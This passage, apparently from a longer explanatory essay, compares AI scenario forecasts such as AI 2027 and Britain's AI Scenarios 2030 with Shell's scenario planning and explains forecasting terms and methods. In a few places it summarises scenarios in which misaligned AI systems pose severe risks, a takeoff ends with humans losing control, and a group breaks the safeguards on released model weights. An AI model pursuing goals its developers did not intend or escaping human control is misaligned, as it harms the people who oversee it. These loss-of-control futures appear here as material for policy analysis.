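# Scenario forecasts of AI's effect on society: how they are written, how they compare with earlier scenario planning, and how accurate they have been

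## What scenario documents are, and the main ones about AI

A scenario describes how the future could unfold, with causes linking each stage to the next. Military planners, policy analysts and business strategists have written scenarios since the 1950s (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025, *Scenarios in Computing Research*). Since 2021, researchers and governments have written a growing number about artificial intelligence (AI), covering how fast it will improve, who will control it, and how it will affect jobs, politics and security. The writers make very different claims for these scenarios.

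In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a single dated story. It begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By mid-2026 China is nationalising its AI research, and during 2027 the AIs of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this their "best guess" and give predictive accuracy as their goal. Fourteen months later Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five different futures. In the one called Slow Burn, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them, and misaligned systems (ones whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended) pose severe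 risks. The Office declined to estimate how likely any of the five is.

A reader in 2028 can compare *AI 2027* with what happened and identify its errors. The five British scenarios can't be checked this way, because the Office expects the real future to mix elements of all of them. They could still fail if events fell outside the range they cover, or if they didn't help anyone plan.

### Will, could and should

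A forecast is a claim about what will happen, specific enough for later events to show it right or wrong. A careful forecaster adds a date and a probability. How forecasts relate to scenarios is less settled. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted studies of the future by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Researchers usually label these predictive, explorative and normative scenarios, and each label has its counterpart among the AI documents:

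- A scenario forecast is a single dated path that its authors offer as a likely or plausible course of events. *AI 2027* is the best-known case.
- A scenario set consists of several contrasting futures for testing plans, usually without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* is one.
- A normative scenario shows what its authors want to happen, or want to prevent, rather than what they expect. This is a little wider than "how to reach a target", since it takes in warnings as well as plans.

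Not everyone accepts that a prediction can be a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues noted that Kahn and Wiener, two early developers of the method, would have rejected the idea, but they chose to count predictions as scenarios because so many practitioners do. The Government Office for Science uses the stricter definition and lists "not predictions" among its principles. Barnett and colleagues found no agreed terminology when they reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenario methods. This confusion matters because "it was only a scenario" can be a fair description of a document or an excuse for a failed forecast. Readers can tell which only if the authors said beforehand what they were claiming.

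One document can also mix the types. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a normative scenario from July 2026, stipulates that the American government makes only good decisions. Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, which includes trying to thwart the Americans when that serves its interests. The document therefore recommends a plan to one government and forecasts how the others would react to it.

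### Seven documents about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, posted *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It is an imagined history of 2022 to 2026, as realistic as he could make it. He thought most serious talk about the future was too abstract, and that writers would learn which possibilities were plausible by writing out a concrete case.

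Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) as a series of essays rather than a story. He extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that far stronger systems would follow by the end of the decade. He wanted to inform the public because he believed that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming.

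Kokotajlo, who had meanwhile worked at OpenAI and left, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The team drew on trend extrapolation and about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which people play the roles of governments, companies and other actors in an imagined crisis. They hoped to start a broad debate about where AI is heading, and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

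*Advanced AI: Possible futures*, by four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, came out three months later. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a runaway acceleration, to help policymakers make decisions under uncertainty. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Each has two endings, as the Centre's web edition, *The future of AI*, shows.

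In June 2026 Daan Juijn, one of those four, published *Europe 2031* with seven co-authors (Juijn, van Baarsen et al., 2026). It tells the story of Europe's slide into irrelevance through two fictional characters. Juijn and colleagues say the story is "not meant to be a prediction" and that they want to spur Europe to act.

*AI Scenarios 2030* appeared in the same month. The Government Office for Science produced it with the AI Security Institute and the British technology ministry to update the scenarios it had built in 2023. The new scenarios differ on six critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course nobody knows. The document is meant to give all British government departments a common baseline for planning.

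The most recent of these scenarios is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement of *AI 2040* (2026).

| Document | Published | Years covered | Form | Type |
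|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | 2022–2026 | One story, year by year | Scenario forecast |
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | To the end of the decade | Essays, 165 pages | Argued forecast, with calls for action |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | From mid-2025, chiefly 2027 | One story, two endings | Scenario forecast |
| *Advanced AI: Possible futures* | July 2025 | Mid-2025 to 2029 or the early 2030s | Five stories, ten endings | Scenario set |
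| *Europe 2031* | June 2026 | January 2025 to March 2031, epilogue in 2034 | One novella | Normative (a warning) |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | To 2030 | Five futures | Scenario set |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | 2026–2040 | One story, with supplements | Normative (a plan) |

Several of these seven documents are connected. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of them. He and Lifland also advised on the Centre for Future Generations study, and Juijn's group thanks the AI Futures Project and names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration. Agreement among the seven is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent documents would be.

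### Four terms from forecasting

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The forecaster could give either year as a summary of the same beliefs. Although 2027 is the most likely year, there is still an 80% chance that human-level AI won't arrive then.

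That gap caused confusion about *AI 2027*. In November 2025 its authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The speed of events within 2027, by contrast, roughly follows their median guess, and they thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible.

A whole history has no median, because nobody can rank complete futures from low to high. Kokotajlo subtitled his 2021 post *Daniel's median future*, but he describes it as a path for which he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible, which is closer to a mode.

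Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. If only four do, the forecaster was probably overconfident. A single event is very little evidence of calibration. Few of the important forecasts about AI have come due, so their calibration is hard to judge. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

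The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Two such forecasts, one right and one wrong, average 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. A scenario without probabilities can't be given a Brier score until someone assigns them.

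### Five terms from AI

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives horizons at 50% and 80% success, calculated from more than a hundred software tasks. The Government Office for Science cites a rise in the 50% horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The 12 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not how long the AI runs unattended, and the AI still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

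Scenario writers rely heavily on this number, but it is imprecise and depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) put the historical error at a factor of about two in each direction, so a measured 12 hours could mean anything from 6 to 24. The error is larger for recent models because the tasks had become too easy for them. METR found the horizon to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. One strong 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

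An automated coder is an AI that can do all the programming work of an AI company. *AI 2027* uses the similar term "superhuman coder". The milestone matters because AI companies can use such a system to improve their own research, which then produces better AI. A long time horizon is evidence that the milestone is near, but it only shows that an AI can complete long, self-contained tasks half the time, which is much less demanding than running a company's whole codebase.

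Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. They report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. Even under a single definition, the framing of the question changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

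Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to superintelligence, and the AI documents differ as much on its length as on any date. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In *AI 2027*, takeoff also lasts about a year. The plan in *AI 2040* is to make it last "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen told Axios. The British scenario named Take-Off uses the word differently, for a future in which progress has accelerated well beyond current trends by 2030.

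### Questions for a writer or a judge

Anyone who writes a scenario document has to settle the following points, and readers evaluating it should look for its answers before they argue about the events it describes.

- Do the authors claim that this will happen, could happen or should happen? If they mix the three, whose behaviour are they forecasting and whose are they assuming? The Government Office for Science left out every policy response by the British government, so that departments could try out their own. A reader who takes the resulting harms as a forecast of Britain in 2030 has misread the exercise.
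- For a single path, which quantities sit at the mode and which at the median, and how wide is the range around them? Does the range grow? The *AI 2027* team considered their account much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because from then on AI's own contribution to research starts to compound.
- What would count as the event? "AGI by 2030" needs a definition, a measure and someone to do the measuring.
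- How could the document turn out wrong, and compared with what? Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from *What 2026 looks like*. He challenged later critics to produce a path that they themselves had written in 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. That is a demanding standard for the critic and a convenient one for the author, but the comparison with other forecasts of the same date is a sound one.
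- Who should do something differently after reading it? Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of some event tells an official little about whether a given policy would change that chance. A scenario can supply the missing link between action and outcome, provided its authors have worked out the causes and not just the dates.

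## Building a set of contrasting futures

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the French government, the RAND Corporation and the American military were planning with scenarios in the 1950s, and that Royal Dutch Shell took the method into business in the 1970s. They trace the standard version, intuitive logics, to Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack. Planners who follow it write a few detailed, plausible futures, using informed judgement as well as data.

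Kahn had studied nuclear war at RAND, where there was almost no record to extrapolate from, and he founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. Shell's planners drew on the institute's expertise from 1967, according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. They used variables as different as raw materials, international politics and cultural values to work out alternative futures up to 2000, partly to test whether growth could continue forever. One of the planners, Jimmy Davidson, then brought in Wack to get senior executives interested. Wack was a former magazine editor who ran planning at Shell's French company (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

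### How Shell's first scenarios failed

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first of two articles he wrote for the *Harvard Business Review*, describes what went wrong with his first attempt in 1970. He built a two-by-two grid from two uncertainties that mattered to Shell in France: how much natural gas would be available, and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured French companies. Writing all four resulting scenarios in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. The bigger problem was that the scenarios didn't help anyone make decisions. They led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another, and managers presumably knew already that gas might be plentiful or scarce.

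The next set, for the whole Shell group, also had four scenarios. One continued the existing plan without surprises. In another, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take. In the third, economic growth fell to half the expected rate, and in the last, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The range was wide and each scenario was consistent, but Shell's top managers couldn't use them, because they described the uncertainties without giving managers a way to reason about them. Wack didn't think the managers were afraid of uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling. For those decisions, though, they had geological theory, surveys and similar sites to reason with.

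So the planners turned to the people whose choices would produce the outcomes. For each oil-producing country, they asked how much oil it had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the money. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but it would then earn more than it could spend, and inflation would erode the surplus. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so it would do better to raise the price than the volume. The planners now had reason to expect producers to hold back oil, which had looked uncertain but turned out to be nearly settled. This doesn't by itself establish that they foresaw the 1973 oil shock.

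Shell's 1972 scenarios used this analysis. In one family of scenarios, supply broke down in 1975. In the other, enough energy remained available, and Wack's team wrote these mainly to show managers how much they would have to assume for that to happen. In one of these, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, and producers had to sell oil that they had good reason to keep. There would also be no spare capacity, so no war or accident could interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of yielding enough. If the finds were independent, the chance that even three provinces would all yield enough was below 3%.

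The technique also works for AI scenarios. For Plateau, its scenario of stalling progress, the Centre for Future Generations lists four assumptions: extra computing power stops helping once developers have used up the good data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly, and funding dries up. Anyone who expects a stall can check whether they believe all four. Some of the assumptions are linked, because investors would probably lose patience if the technology stopped improving.

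Even the 1972 scenarios changed little at Shell, where Wack found that no more than a third of the critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that he should have been trying to change managers' "microcosm", the mental picture of the world within which they judge every option, because even a good document was useless if that picture stayed the same.

In 1973 the planners therefore dropped the comfortable scenarios and made the disruption part of the expected future. For the remaining optimists they added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. Those were the typical times for bringing a new plant into service and for paying it off, so managers could estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Wack believed that this set did change minds. But he was judging his own work, and the oil embargo that began the same year would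 have changed minds anyway.

### What is already settled

Wack began to divide the future into predetermined elements and uncertainties while working on the French grid, and his team later found more predetermined elements when it studied oil producers. A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

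The search for predetermined elements comes first because it uncovers what Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of Wack's private papers, calls the true uncertainties. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* suggests four places to look: demographic trends, economic action and reaction, trends that cannot continue, and scheduled events. But planners have mostly neglected this half of the method, according to Burt and Wright's *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*.

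Some near-term developments in AI follow from investments already made. In Plateau, developers train models with well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations by mid-2026, more than 100 times the scale of GPT-4. They do this despite an economic downturn because they had funded the data centres and begun building them before it started. A scenario writer can find out how much computing capacity is under construction today and include it in every scenario in the set.

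Scenario writers can easily stretch the category too far. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the predecessor of the current British set, lists several "more certain" drivers behind all five of its futures. One is that a few companies will probably stay at or near the frontier of AI. That is a forecast about competition, not an event that has already occurred, and it fits awkwardly with the two scenarios that have the highest possible score for open access.

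When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, it treated high AI capability as a given and kept only the three more advanced futures, according to the Government Office for Science. That choice is defensible given how fast AI has improved, and it let the department concentrate on how the health system would use the technology. But the department can no longer use the set to test a plan against slow progress. Wack thought that studies of the future usually went wrong through poor observation rather than poor reasoning, so a planner who treats an uncertainty as settled should be able to point to the observation that justifies it.

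### The two-axis grid

Several people turned Wack's craft into a method others could learn. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001) recounts that Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, passed on his habit of seeking out unusual informants, reasoning that conventional sources give a planner no advantage over anyone else. Kees van der Heijden, quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*, said that forecasting produced answers, whereas scenario planning "had made people ask the crucial questions". In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Paul Schoemaker presented the method as a way to correct overconfidence and tunnel vision, and told managers to identify the basic trends and uncertainties before constructing scenarios.

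Despite Wack's bad experience with it, the grid is probably the form that most planners learn. It goes as follows:

1. Name the decision and the date. A ministry planning its workforce for 2030 needs different scenarios from a company choosing where to build data centres.
2. List the drivers, meaning anything that could change the outcome of the decision. The Uncertainty Project, a website on decision methods, recommends 10 to 20.
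3. Rank the drivers by importance, then rank them again by uncertainty. Those that are important but fairly certain go into every story. Those that score high on both are the critical uncertainties.
4. Pick two critical uncertainties and describe both ends of each. They should be independent of one another, because otherwise one of the four cells will make no sense.
5. Write a story for each cell, with causes that lead from today to the end date, and give it a memorable name.
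6. Choose warning signs that would show early on which story is coming true.

Speed of progress and concentration of control, the two variables that chiefly separate the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, suit such a grid. In the fast futures AI automates its own research and quickly becomes autonomous and general. In the gradual ones progress levels off and developers turn to narrower products. A planner who used only these two variables might fill the cells like this:

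| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | One company automates its research and pulls away from its rivals. Its government has to decide whether to take control. | Several companies and states automate research at about the same time. None of them dares to slow down. |
| Gradual progress | AI becomes a useful but limited product, and most customers depend on one supplier. | Cheap, specialised models run everywhere, and nobody has much of a lead. |

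Planners need observable thresholds for warning signs. The Centre for Future Generations defines several in its account of its methods. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. A developer is a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, count as powerful if developers used more than 10²⁷ operations to train them. Outsiders can check the training threshold fairly easily but would struggle to check the threefold speed-up, particularly since a company may have agents capable of it without using them that way.

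Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, compare this kind of monitoring to a pilot's use of radar and radio reports from planes ahead. By that comparison, a ministry can make little use of a warning sign that only the developer can see, unless the developer has to report it.

Wack recommended three scenarios, and never more than four. Of the three, two should describe really different worlds, and the other should be a "surprise-free" future that matches what managers already expect, which he included to show how fragile it was. He also warned against arranging futures along a single line. Readers given three such futures will take the middle one as the forecast, and readers given an optimistic and a pessimistic one will expect something halfway between.

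The 2026 British set has this problem. Its five futures fall into three groups, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The Government Office for Science repeats that these are not predictions, but a busy official will still be tempted to plan for "continued". The Centre for Future Generations has a different problem, because its ten endings are a lot for a reader to absorb. In his second *Scenarios* article, Wack recalls telling a futurist that a set of six scenarios was beautifully written, then admitting when pressed that it was impenetrable. Wack had made the same mistake, since Shell's 1972 set also had six.

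### What two axes leave out

Plateau has two endings that share a story until mid-2027. Both belong in the cell for gradual progress and competing developers, so the grid alone would give a planner no reason to write both. In the first, A Bright Winter, the largest training run so far disappoints and investment collapses. Cheap, open models still spread, defenders keep up with cybercrime, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool. In the second, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and a rival company then releases the weights of a comparable model with safeguards built in. A research collective breaks the safeguards in December 2027. Ransomware overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments, and lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China rush to ban the open release of large models.

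Three of the Centre's scenarios also have to share the two cells for fast progress. One is about diplomacy, another about an arms race between the United States and China, and the third about a takeoff that can end in humans losing control. Separating all three requires another variable, such as whether states sign a treaty or whether AI systems keep to their developers' goals.

What happens to ordinary people depends on more than speed and control. In two of the 2026 British futures, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI reaches the same broad level and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, humans stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy, companies replace a large share of their office workers and most of the profits go abroad. This difference probably matters more to an employment ministry than the number of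 companies at the frontier of AI.

The two variables may not be independent either. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow into a large one, and fast progress would then tend to produce a dominant developer. Futurescreening repeats Wack's more general point that in the real world no variable ever changes on its own.

### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The planner gives each one a few possible values, lists every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. With *n* uncertainties and *k* values each, there are *kⁿ* combinations, so the list soon becomes too long to read. Planners therefore test small groups of values rather than whole futures. For example, five uncertainties with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Any pair of values from two different uncertainties occurs in 2³ = 8 of them, so ruling out one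 pair removes a quarter of the list. There are 40 such pairs to check. Ruling out a pair by mistake also removes a quarter of the futures.

The Government Office for Science used this approach in 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts over the course of the project and began with 27 smaller uncertainties, which it clustered into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The Office called this "an unrealistically binary simplification" and accepted it as the only way to reach a manageable number. It tested every outcome against every other, which cut the 32 combinations to 13. Experts then voted, and the Office settled on five that it considered diverse and interesting enough. Only at that stage did it bring back the detail, writing full narratives and scoring each future from 1 to 5:

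| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The 2026 set has six uncertainties, because the Office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. Scoring each on a five-point scale allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The Office describes reviewing and adjusting its old framework rather than working through them all. Four of the five new futures can be traced to ones in the table above, so the 2023 vote still shapes what British officials plan for.

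The scores are rough and relative to what seemed possible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI far better than today's. The Office also gives Slow Burn two different scores for access, a 2 in its comparison of the two sets and a 3 in the scenario itself.

The Centre for Future Generations started from a longer list of 25 parameters that could change major decisions about policy, investment or research, and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. The nine are economically useful agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, alignment methods that work even on superhuman AI, a narrow American lead over China, a clear front-runner, powerful open-weight models, an escalating rivalry between the American and Chinese governments, and a multilateral safety agreement. It set aside others, including an invasion of Taiwan, which it saw as a cause of changes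 in the nine, and job losses, which it saw as an effect. The British office had good reason to include jobs, because AI's capabilities don't determine how employers will use it, and leaving jobs out of a study of work would remove its main question.

Each of the nine parameters is simply true or false, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre removed pairs and triplets that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and describes four cuts:

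- An arms race without automated AI research. The Centre thought governments would not make AI a top security priority unless it was improving itself.
- Failed alignment without automated AI research. Less capable AI would be less dangerous, so the question seemed less important.
- A clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

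These four cuts alone would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. (The first two leave 5 of the 8 combinations of the three parameters they involve, the third leaves 7 of 8, and the fourth leaves 3 of 4. The cuts don't restrict whether useful agents exist, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2.) The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures by discussing which differences would matter to a policymaker. If these four cuts were the main ones, most of the narrowing came from that discussion rather than from logic.

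In the later stages, the Centre moved the scenarios further from the original list. It consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. Its drafts had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was equally plausible, so Arms Race now has an ending for each. The Centre also added numbers to the finished stories. The computing power used for the largest training run grows at first by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, and the growth slows at a different rate in each scenario. Because the Centre chose these growth rates to fit the stories, the resulting curves help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence for them.

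### Futures that drop out

The four cuts differ in kind. The one about the front-runner removes a contradiction, because an American developer that is a year ahead of everyone can't be less than a year ahead of China. But even this cut goes a little too far. It also removes the future in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone, which fits both definitions as they are worded.

The omission concerning open-weight models is more serious. The Centre says it left out the harmless case "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the set had to stay small. Its threshold for large-scale misuse is very high: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3% in election outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful open-weight models have a 50% chance of appearing and that, if they do, misuse on this scale has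 a 20% chance of following. The omitted futures would then have a 40% probability, and the open-weight futures kept in the set only 10%.

A reader who takes the set as a guide to how likely each outcome is will conclude that open models lead to catastrophe. A government that used it to decide whether to restrict open models would see the dangers of openness and few of its benefits. The Centre deserves credit for publishing its reasons, since otherwise nobody could notice the gap. Other writers should do the same and state whether each deleted combination was impossible, unlikely or just less interesting.

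Both British sets of scenarios deliberately leave out British policy, and this distorts them. The 2023 document itself acknowledges that "it is implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Other governments do act in these futures. In Take-Off, for instance, the US government brings the leading American companies into a partnership that controls access to the best systems. A department that compares its policy with this background will probably overrate the policy, because other departments' actions would have produced some of the improvement anyway.

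In 2023 the Office also left out any largely favourable future, since most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. As a result, the scenarios gave officials many problems to consider but few opportunities. Wack would have objected to that imbalance. Rohrbeck Heger's *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019) quotes his view that scenarios help protect against risk and discover new options, and that discovery matters more in the long run. The 2026 set partly corrects the omission with Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and allied countries agree on safety standards.

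But the revision opened a different gap, because no scenario now combines very capable AI with low use. Unpredictable Advanced AI, from 2023, described systems as capable as the scale allowed that few people used. The Office merged it into Take-Off, where adoption is high. The Office admits that very capable AI could still see little use, for example if laws, habits or restricted access hold organisations back. An official who wants to explore what happens if hospitals don't use very capable AI will have to write a new scenario.

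### Why the 2023 set needed replacing

The Government Office for Science gathered the evidence for its first set of scenarios between April and September 2023, in time for a summit on AI safety that November. It warned that parts of the work might soon be out of date, but it did not publish the scenarios until April 2025, and it replaced them fourteen months later.

The lower end of the capability scale had become the most outdated. In 2023 the Office thought that AI in 2030 might still be limited to "call and response", meaning that it would answer requests under human oversight. By June 2026 the Office was describing existing systems as highly autonomous, so AI had passed the bottom of the range more than three years before 2030. The new lower end is much higher. In Slow Burn, which replaces AI Disappoints, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. The Office says it introduced the new scenario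 because AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

Other conditions had also changed. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost far less to train than its Western rivals, and China later led in open-weight systems. American policy shifted from safety towards growth.

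The list of uncertainties lasted much better than the ranges. When the Office reviewed its five uncertainties, it decided that they still covered the main questions, and it changed little beyond separating out jobs, moving one item and renaming some headings. A writer can therefore expect to keep the framework for several years, but should check at least once a year whether any of the end points has already come true. The Centre for Future Generations had to do this before it had finished, because one of its original 25 parameters was the result of the November 2024 American presidential election, which took place while the Centre was collecting comments on its drafts.

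## Writing one likely path, year by year

Planners who write a set of scenarios choose the futures before writing any of them. Daniel Kokotajlo instead starts from the present and tries not to decide the ending in advance. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote that most authors pick an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point.

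He used the same basic procedure for that post and, with his co-authors, for *AI 2027*:

1. Start from the present and write the most plausible account you can of the next period. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year at a time. The first period of *AI 2027* ran to mid-2025, and most of its 2027 goes month by month.
2. Treat that account as fact, including the details you had to invent.
3. Ask what the people, companies and governments in the story would do next, and write the following period.
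4. Repeat until the story reaches an ending.
5. Discard the draft and start again from the present.

The team describes the fifth step in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's 2021 post has only the other four.

A writer who treats the earlier periods of a scenario as fact runs into questions that someone making separate predictions might never ask. Once Kokotajlo had filled his story with popular chatbots, he had to work out what they would say when users asked them about their feelings. He guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give a dull official answer and that users would then demand more personality. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that he wouldn't have thought about any of this without going year by year.

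Writing a scenario year by year carries early mistakes forward. Kokotajlo admitted that at many points he had written something implausible because he couldn't think of anything better, and everything later in the story rests on those guesses. Starting again lets the writer fix them. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project describes planning a normative scenario in which the United States and China would agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team then noticed that the two countries would need technology to check on each other, much of which didn't exist, so it went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

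That repair was legitimate because the team had chosen the outcome in advance. The same repair is riskier in a forecast, because a writer who remembers how the last draft ended may add events just to reach that ending again. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Throwing away the whole draft probably reduced the risk, though they still remembered what was in it.

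### From the first draft to publication

*What 2026 looks like* grew out of a remote workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank that forecasts AI. Many participants wrote fiction, such as a day in the life of a character in 2035. Kokotajlo wrote a dated timeline and later expanded it, which he thinks took about two months of half-time work. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out", he wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2027*.

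The sequel took the equivalent of five people working full-time for more than half a year, by his estimate. Eli Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland described the division of labour to podcast host Daniel Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had the overall vision and supplied much of the broad narrative. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of 2024 and drafted much of it near the end, while Lifland concentrated on the timeline and takeoff forecasts. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. Scott Alexander joined as a volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the final one. He spent much less time on the project than the others, but Lifland thinks he probably contributed a great deal to its success.

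The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024. More than 100 people commented on it at the end of that month, in the largest of several rounds of review. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed it in total. The reviewers included Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, and Daan Juijn, who later published *Europe 2031*. After the December round, the team spent a couple of months working through the comments and building the website.

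Politics was especially hard to predict, even with advice from congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law, but in reality it didn't, and the published story has no meaningful regulation. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story because the writers had to pick someone, and Kokotajlo warned Sun not to read much into it.

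They were less willing to change the dates. During the project, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself) moved from 2027 to 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that they kept the original year because it was still the one Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one faster than about four in five of the futures he could imagine. Lifland also told Filan that shifting the story by a year, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work, but that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power.

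A long narrative tends to keep the dates its authors expected when they started writing. Writers can avoid this by numbering the months from a milestone, such as the first automated coder, and adding calendar dates only in the final draft.

### How many surprises to include

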